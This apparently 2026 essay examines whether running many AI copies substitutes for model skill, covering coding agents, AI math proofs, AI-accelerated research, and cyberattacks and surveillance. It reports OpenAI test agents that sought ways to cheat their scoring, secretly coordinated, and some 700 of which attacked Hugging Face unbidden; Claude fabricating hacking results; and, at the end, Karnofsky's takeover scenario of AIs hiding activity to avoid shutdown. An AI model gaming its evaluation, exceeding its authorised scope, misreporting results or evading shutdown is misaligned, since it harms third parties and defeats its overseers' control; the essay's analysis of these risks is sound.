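All the teams did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent at repairing software faults. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that adding agents tended to worsen results once a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of a test. Their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

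Newer models show a similar pattern on bigger jobs. Lyu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol build 60 randomly chosen programs or libraries, either alone or by delegating to as many as 20 subagents. On the 30 programs that came with a working version to compare against, delegation raised the average share of hidden tests passed from 76.2% to 77.4% and the cost from $5.69 to $18.32. On the 30 libraries with only a written specification, it raised the score from 67.7% to 70.6% and the cost from $3.02 to $11.56. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better. The gains are also small compared with random variation, since two runs of the same set-up on the same program differed by about 7 points on average.

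One part of the study tests Finnveden's assumption almost directly. Lyu and colleagues gave the main agent subagents from a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tokens cost less than a tenth as much. These teams scored about two points below a single strong agent on both sets of tasks and cost more in total.

Subagents helped more on the hardest programs, where they added an average of 8.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of this gain came from extra checking, because a single agent often stopped as soon as its own narrow tests passed. When Lyu and colleagues added a short instruction to explore the working version thoroughly first, the single agent gained 6.7 points and cost 50% more, while the full team cost 275% more. The benefit of a team shrank to 6.0 points with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which checked more of its own work. If this continues, adding subagents will help better models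 less.

Adding agents can make a project harder to manage. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a project on which a manager agent divided work among two, four or eight engineer agents. The group of eight changed more files, but the manager lost control of which agent was doing what. Four agents did help on some projects. They raised the share of tests passed from 3.5% to 31.7% on one project for less than three times the cost, but only from 0.3% to 1.2% on another for nearly seven times the cost.

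The most impressive team projects had excellent ways to check the agents' work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run. The 100,000-line compiler took two weeks and just under $20,000 to produce, and it could compile the Linux operating system. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests, because the agents would otherwise have solved the wrong problem.

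At first the agents worked in parallel by each choosing a different failing test. When they moved on to compiling Linux, which was effectively one giant test, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini made the extra agents useful again with a better test, which used an existing compiler for most of the files and the new one for the rest, so that each agent had different bugs to find.

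Carlini's project also needed a good enough model. The previous version, Opus 4.5, could write a working compiler, but not one that could compile large real projects. Even Opus 4.6 never managed one small part of the job, which required code to fit within 32 kilobytes, because its attempts came out at over 60.

The software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents on one project. Some planned, others wrote code, and another judged whether the work was finished. The agents wrote over a million lines of code, according to *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026). Cursor told Fortune (2026) that such projects had become possible partly because models were smarter and could stay coherent for much longer.

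### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

If many attempts can make up for lack of skill on very hard problems, they should do so in mathematics, where proofs can be checked almost perfectly. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, software can reject any step that doesn't follow from the ones before. A model can therefore produce thousands of flawed arguments without harm, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains. Somebody must still confirm that the proof addresses the right statement.

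OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents working at once solved the problem by proving that the standard equations for a moving fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion output tokens. Each agent averaged around 41 tokens per second, close to the speed Finnveden assumed for his streams. At 240,000 tokens per working day, one person would need more than 2,000 years to think that much.

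OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, rather than making 10,000 independent attempts and using Lean to find one that worked. OpenAI's staff told some groups to prove that the fluid's flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down, and later passed the best ideas from one group to another. Lean was used only after the agents had an argument, and writing and checking the formal version took another 17 hours. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many wrong arguments the agents produced or how they recognised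 them.

Better models mattered too. OpenAI used an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra", which had been in training only since August 28. During the run, OpenAI replaced it with a version that had been trained further. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. If they wrote at the same speed as the other agents, they used less than 1% as many tokens. OpenAI then gave their solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

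OpenAI could separate the effects of numbers and skill by giving 10,000 copies of an older model the same problem, or by giving 100 copies of the new model much more time. Its account doesn't include either experiment.

Other results needed far less computing. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems on which mathematicians had made no major progress for at least a decade. Willison reports that each solution cost less than $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol prices, but that OpenAI didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent as much on and failed to solve. At $20 per million output tokens, $2,000 pays for at most 100 million tokens. That is still more than a year of human thought, but less than a thousandth of what the Navier–Stokes agents wrote.

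The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks more like a partnership between one mathematician, Levent Alpöge, and a very able model, Claude. They worked together for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge chose the general approach and a simpler problem to imitate. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that Claude then "far outpaced me" and supplied dozens of surprising steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations.

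International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many copies worked on the proof or how much computing they used, but there were probably several copies. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, or about 200 million tokens at a guess of 12 tokens per line. One copy writing 50 tokens per second would have needed about 47 days just to write it. Many copies can also easily share the work of writing out a known argument in Lean, since software can check every piece.

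The ideas in the proof are harder to attribute to numbers. The mathematician Jonathan Keating told Hindustan Times that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, combined many things people had already toyed with. A wide search could make that kind of discovery. But at first glance, he thought the Riemann proof used something completely different. In March, Terence Tao had said that such problems probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields, according to Understanding AI. Claude may have made that connection through better judgement, a huge search or both, and nobody outside Anthropic can yet tell which.

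More capable models seem to have been necessary, while running many copies mostly made the work broader and faster. In 2025 OpenAI already had enough chips to run GPT-5 as millions of digital workers, but no such proofs appeared until much better models were available. This evidence is not conclusive, because no company is known to have spent millions of dollars running the older models on one mathematical problem.

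Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test" (quoted by thezvi). Even if he is right, much valuable work has no definite test.

### The price of a missing checker

If checking answers is free and always accurate, more attempts can almost fully make up for less skill. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs about 200 attempts for a 98% chance of at least one success, and a model that succeeds a fourteenth as often needs about 2,800. The AIs Finnveden describes, whose tokens could be worth a fourteenth as much as a researcher's, could make up the difference with more attempts, provided the problems were not impossible for them.

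Making up for lack of skill with many attempts works much less well if a person has to check them. At five minutes per attempt, checking 200 takes about 17 hours and checking 2,800 takes almost six working weeks, by which time an expert might have solved the problem without AI.

Using more AI systems therefore helps most with formal proofs, software that has thorough tests, and research that can be divided neatly among many sources. It helps less when each step depends on the last, as in the Minecraft plans. It helps least when a problem needs an idea the model lacks, or when a company must choose a long-term strategy. Copies of a model can all recommend the same bad plan for the same reason, and the company may not find out for years.

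## What AI agents have done to the pace of AI research

Computers can check some of the work in AI research, but the rest takes longer to judge. A researcher who tries a new training method gets a score within hours or days, but may not learn for a year whether it was a better idea than the ones left untried. If large numbers of imperfect AIs can transform any profession early, it should be AI research, because the work happens on computers, AI companies own the chips, their staff can use new models before customers do, and no regulator has to approve an experiment.

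Most of what outsiders know about how agents affected the pace of AI research in 2026 comes from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has published counts of how its researchers use agents, while Anthropic has published its own estimates and let METR examine its internal data. The companies measured different things, so nobody can combine their figures into one for the whole industry.

### Three agent workdays for every human one

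At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000. OpenAI also measured the agents' total running time in eight-hour workdays. Before June, the agents together ran for less time than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, even though the company had paused some training that summer.

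Running time is a poor guide to output, because eight hours spent on a dead end still count as a full workday. The agents would already be doing slightly more work than the people if their average hour achieved a third as much as a person's, but less than a third as much work as the people if it achieved a tenth as much. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and the engineers who maintain the computers.

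OpenAI used a classification by Epoch AI to sort the tokens the agents wrote into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the results. Research and infrastructure code was the largest category in January. Every category had grown by August, with big increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Token counts may understate the agents' part in planning, since a plan for a month's work can fit on a page while the code for it takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI reports that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

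Several OpenAI teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. These declines are harder to inflate than a count of lines of code, because researchers would go back to asking people if the agents' advice didn't work.

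Each active experimenter also ran more experiments in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The increase wasn't due only to agents, since the company also had far more computing power.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and excluded sessions where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a researcher still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

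OpenAI still considers it has met its goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Regular human intervention therefore doesn't contradict the claim. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

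Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's data contradict forecasts of imminent superintelligence. Many of those forecasts extend METR's benchmark-based chart of how long a task AI can complete. At OpenAI, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks mislead because their designers choose tasks that software can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He is probably right that agents perform differently on benchmarks and in real work, but less clearly right that their progress in real work is slow. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI's researchers have been giving agents higher-level work as the agents improve, which could hold success rates down.

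### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of staff numbers and computing power, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to the passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free tokens and access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

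METR measured progress with an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

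METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training can't explain the acceleration, but it is much less sure how much of the acceleration AI caused. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

The figure of 1.9 depends on models the public could not use at the time. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. The company's earlier estimate, which left out the newest models, was 1.7. An outsider who looked only at released models could argue that there was one jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and no lasting change of pace. Lorica notes that the estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are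 included.

METR gives two reasons why its acceleration estimate of 1.9 could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But the estimate could also be too low, because Anthropic is still automating more of its research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

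Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can roughly compare the 1.9 with published benchmark scores, but they mostly have to trust the 80%.

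Although agents at Anthropic still mostly assist people, METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. It found no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this finding, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

### How much credit AI deserves

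Anthropic's own estimates have moved in the same direction. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. A private version was less definite, giving a central estimate of just under two but adding that a figure above two seemed plausible. METR used the private numbers to calculate that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

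Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argued from METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study. A few days before her post, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, in a securities filing.

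An acceleration of this size is still well short of what Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point. One forecaster quoted by thezvi extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This forecast depends on the recent trend continuing, but METR warns that METR may have missed important bottlenecks.

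METR's 80% has also met a serious challenge. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has good reason to buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

software progress = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research computing⁰·⁴⁵.

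If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research computing to keep up, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%. Tadepalli includes the extra chips in the formula and concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration at Anthropic.

Part of this dispute is about what "due to" means. If Anthropic bought the chips because its AI was producing more ideas worth testing, AI was an indirect cause of the progress made with them. But the distinction between labour and computing still matters to anyone who wants to run millions of AI researchers. By Greenblatt's formula, doubling progress without any extra computing takes about 3.5 times as much labour, and increasing it tenfold takes about 66 times as much.

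### Why staff can report a twelvefold gain

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A few months earlier, using Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated about half that gain. METR found that Anthropic's progress had only doubled.

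The easiest explanation is that the employees are wrong. They answered informal polls on Slack without much thought, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence, as Infobae reports. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

People can also misjudge whether AI speeds up their work or slows it down. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Afterwards they believed that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer with AI, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

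That trial used tools from early 2025. METR now thinks AI probably helps programmers more than it did then, but it has only very weak evidence of how much, according to Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. One difficulty is that METR can't repeat the experiment because programmers have become too reluctant to work without AI.

Even accurate reports of a large personal gain could go with a much smaller gain for the company. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked through the reasons in July, in an analysis with which some of his colleagues disagree. He started with code, not polls. Anthropic's contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped with nothing else. In the simplest economic model of this kind,

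research output = code⁰·⁵ × other work⁰·⁵,

so eight times as much code makes a researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. The bottleneck formula would allow at most a doubling, because half the job hasn't sped up. But it assumes that code is useful only in a fixed proportion to everything else, and in that case researchers would have had no reason to write eight times as much. They must be getting some value from the extra code, perhaps by testing ideas they would once have tried to settle by argument.

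AI agents speed up a company's overall progress less than they speed up its researchers' work, because research also needs computing power. Under Greenblatt's formula, a 2.8-fold gain in labour produces a 1.8-fold gain in overall progress.

If the twelvefold reports are accurate but mainly describe coding, the same two steps give a researcher who is about 3.5 times as productive and a company that progresses almost exactly twice as fast. Kwa admits that the half share for coding is a guess, so the close match with METR's estimate is partly luck. If employees produced 12 times as much of everything, the formula would give progress nearly four times as fast, well above METR's range.

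Kwa thinks the true gain per researcher is probably a factor of around 2.5, because AI speeds up routine code more than the code that matters most. Some of the extra code is also padding. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote more lines for each task when they could use AI, by a very uncertain factor of around 1.8. If the same were true at Anthropic, Kwa's estimate would fall to roughly 2, and the gain for the company would be about 1.4 or 1.5. Other code works but hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He also suspects that people write more code because it has become more fun.

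### Choosing experiments better than the experts

Experiments use scarce chips, so choosing them well should matter a great deal. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately from programming. They wrote eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described an experiment in words, a separate coding agent wrote the code and ran it on one H100 chip, and the model read the results and chose what to try next. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

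The testers also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Two or more experts attempted each problem, with the same coding agent and limits as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, so it could reach a given score with less than half the chip time. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight problems. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

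This advantage comes from better judgement, which more copies of a weaker model would not automatically supply. More copies could propose more experiments, but they would still have to decide which one to run on the chip. Jaffe and Sherburn note that even a bigger cluster would not be a full substitute. It can run more experiments at once, but a researcher who learns from each result before choosing the next experiment needs time for many rounds.

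Models' efficiency, or how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores, which ignore how much chip time they used, have doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

The experts' other skills remain untested. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and made sure that each experiment gave quick, clear feedback. Deciding which problem a laboratory should spend a year on is a different skill, and OpenAI's agents seem to use it least.

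### Scoring Finnveden's prediction

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's research organisation looked a lot like the early phase that Finnveden had described three years earlier. Agents ran for more hours than people worked but often needed help with longer tasks, and people still decided what the research was for.

But Finnveden predicted that AI would come to contribute more to research than humans do, and running time can't establish whether it has. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check for that company. If its progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI its present pace would fall by a little under two-fifths. If AI caused half of the increase, the pace would fall by about a quarter. Without its human researchers, Anthropic would presumably make almost no progress. This evidence suggests that AI is now a major contributor to AI research, but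 not yet the main one.

The prediction also included a reason why AI would catch up, but the evidence favours the caveat at the end of his essay, that AI may take over one task at a time. OpenAI's staff say its agents excel at fixing problems with research infrastructure but do little of the high-level planning. Claude Opus 5.5 can outdo experts at choosing experiments for a problem that somebody else has picked. These strengths are specialised, and a company benefits from them more by giving AI the right tasks than by running a huge number of mediocre attempts at all of them.

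Some of the biggest gains came with better models. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026, when staff had Claude Mythos Preview. Running more agents may also have helped, since researchers have a reason to run more of them when the models are better. Neither company has published a comparison that separates the two effects.

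## What cheap, numerous AI changes in security

Cheap labour helps a hacker more directly than it helps a researcher, because the hacker finds out at once whether a break-in worked. A criminal who has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting into any given company, and doesn't care which, can expect about five break-ins from trying 5,000 companies. Defenders have a harder job because an intruder may need only one weakness, and a company that finds and repairs 99% of 500 weaknesses still has five left.

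Until recently, attackers and defenders were both short of skilled people. In an open letter in April 2026, the British business secretary told companies that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals (extracts in Computer Weekly, *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*). A criminal could automatically scan 5,000 companies for an obvious flaw, but couldn't study all 5,000 networks. Defenders had far more code than their people could check.

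Failed attempts can set off alarms, though, and a company that notices one can block many later ones. The formula for repeated attempts leaves this out, so it overestimates how much extra attempts help against a victim who is paying attention.

### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) confirms that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

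In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. At that ratio, one person could supervise about two dozen such jobs at once. The group mostly used standard security tools that anyone can download, so it mainly gained labour from AI.

Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But checking a password is quick. The campaign combined mediocre work on many targets at once with an easy way to find the parts that succeeded, so it resembles Finnveden's early phase more closely than almost anything in AI research does.

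A contest in April 2025 had shown similar limits. AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy hacking challenges, about as well as the 403 human teams did, according to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025). Humans did far better on the final challenges, which took several steps.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker, several criminals and a state spy who each attacked many victims, which would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing login data from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for hacking, and concluded that the most dangerous attackers now differ from the rest in how well they organise their AI agents, not in technical skill.

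None of the hacking cases in the 2026 report involved Anthropic's strongest models. That supports the view that weaker AI can do harm, although Anthropic picked the most notable cases and can see only the attackers who use Claude.

### Enough readers for everything collected

A similar shortage used to limit surveillance, because governments could collect far more data than their officials could read. Sarah Hamid of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, is cited by The Living Library as saying that the technical bottleneck has shifted from collecting data to analyzing it quickly.

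A rough calculation illustrates how much AI could loosen it. Suppose a security service intercepts 4,000 tokens of messages a day, or about 3,000 words, from each of a million people. At Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, it would need nearly 17,000 officials reading full-time. A model could read the same messages for $400 a day at 10 cents per million tokens, the price Milkweed gave for output at the level of GPT-4.

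Some governments have started to use AI this way. A Chinese operation that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a system that gathers data from the country's mobile operators and compiles dossiers on people. Anthropic also found that an Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of social media posts and then chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

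Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Their targets could change if surveillance costs almost nothing per person, since a government would then need little reason to watch someone.

Surveillance suits mediocre AI unusually well. A law firm can't use 10,000 pieces of legal advice if most are wrong, because its clients would suffer and then leave. But when a secret police force wrongly flags someone as a dissident, that person suffers most of the harm. The force can have an officer check the result, or leave it unchecked. All the surveillance cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which are weaker than Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Banning the users did not always stop them. After its ban, the Malian government ran its system locally with other companies'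 models.

Democracies also hold a lot of unread material. US foreign intelligence programmes collect enormous quantities of Americans' communications, and Just Security warns that language models would expand what the government can do with them.

### Seven hundred agents against Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking problems, and each was supposed to work alone. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible problems. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another.

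*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI would score their work.

The agents worked together rather than just making 700 separate attempts. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of those. Agents that had almost used up their budgets ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the results. When one agent made a breakthrough in the attack, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and built on it. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably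 could not have reached, however long it ran.

This incident is some of the best evidence so far that using many agents can add to what skill alone achieves. But the individual agents were already good hackers. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model known for its persistence, so we can't tell from the incident what 700 poor hackers would have achieved. The group also worked inefficiently. Agents duplicated one another's work and sometimes came into conflict, and the attack produced little that would help them fool the scoring system.

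Two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist spent only six days investigating at OpenAI and looked mostly at July 7 to 13. They did not examine the earlier incidents during training or the breach of OpenAI's own systems that followed them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their account, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they point out a removal.

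### Twenty-three successes in 23 completed runs

The December 2026 results from the UK's AI Security Institute depend much less on the number of AI systems. According to the institute, Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its earlier test, a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that on a harder network the institute built later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

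Extra copies of a model don't help on a network where one copy succeeds every time, and they may not help where the model never succeeds. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors therefore looks like a difference in skill. According to Digital Today, AISI found in April that GPT-5.5 needed about ten minutes for a task that could take a human expert 12 hours. Models like these are specialised AI at or above expert level in parts of security.

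Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. If the same skill worked on real companies, an attacker could spend $10,000 at the lower price to target about 60 of them at once.

It might not work nearly as well on them. Safeguards were missing, there were no human defenders, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute had also disabled one Windows protection for technical reasons and used systems without the latest security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks today. However, the models started without login details, and automated protection was running.

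The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Its deputy technology chief thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from a separate test on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

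### Whether attack or defence gains more

Defenders have a big advantage because a software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Defenders can also search their code for flaws before releasing it. If they fix every flaw that a given model can find, an attacker running a million copies of that model won't find any more in that code.

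AI companies have tried to give defenders time to do this. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos with some of the largest technology companies before any public release, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Models and programmes of this kind have found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). It also planned to open the most advanced security abilities of its Astra model to a group of testers first and then to more defenders.

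AI has made security flaws much cheaper to find, so fixing them is becoming the bottleneck. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that two British government pilots used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in government systems. That total shows that flaws can be fixed on a large scale, but not how quickly these were fixed. The NCSC now tells organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, which would be a drastic change for many. An engineer may have to test a repair, wait for a quiet night to install it and restart equipment that people depend on. Some old machines can't take updates at all.

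This delay is the main reason to think attackers will gain more. Their tools are improving quickly and don't have to be the best available. The security company Forescout tested 50 models and found that all of them could complete basic research into software flaws, whereas 55% had failed a year earlier. DeepSeek 3.2, an open model that anyone can download, handled basic tasks for less than 70 cents in total. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on security tasks in 2025 and that the gap has narrowed since, though it doesn't know whether open models will match the latest jumps. A head start of a few months is plenty for a company that updates its software every week but does little for a power plant whose control systems are decades old.

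Even with better software, attackers still have many ways in. In the NCSC's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four routes, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Two of these routes, deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, can work even when the software has no flaws. AI can help defenders detect attacks, but attackers also automate their response to detection. Anthropic describes Russian-linked spies whose AI agents automatically reworked any tools that security products recognised, which shifted work back to defenders.

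In an April interview described in Clarke's *Top cybersecurity chief warns of AI dangers*, NCSC head Richard Horne said the new models were "not finding new attacks", only exposing more weaknesses. By November he was warning that attackers could exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a once unimaginable scale and pace, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. In the December test, the models also devised new techniques.

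Over the next few years, AI will probably help attackers more than defenders overall, because so many organisations are slow to make repairs they already know they need. Defenders may well gain more in widely used software that its makers can update centrally. That advantage could grow if AI becomes able to write and test repairs as cheaply as it finds flaws.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

People have directed most of the attacks so far. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considered what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities worked together to overthrow human civilisation. He set aside the question of why they would want to, and argued that they could win by numbers alone.

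His argument starts from the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it. Suppose a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. A year has about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the AI could run

10³⁰ ÷ (10¹⁴ × 3.15×10⁷) ≈ 320 million copies

for a year. Karnofsky puts the number at several hundred million, or 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. Each copy could do anything that a person working remotely can do. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip, until there were billions of them.

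Karnofsky thinks an AI population this large would probably find a way to keep people from switching off its servers, for example by recruiting human allies or by hiding what it was doing on a company's machines. It could then build enough military strength to overpower everyone else. AIs owned by other companies and governments would be no protection if they all took the same side. He expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly.

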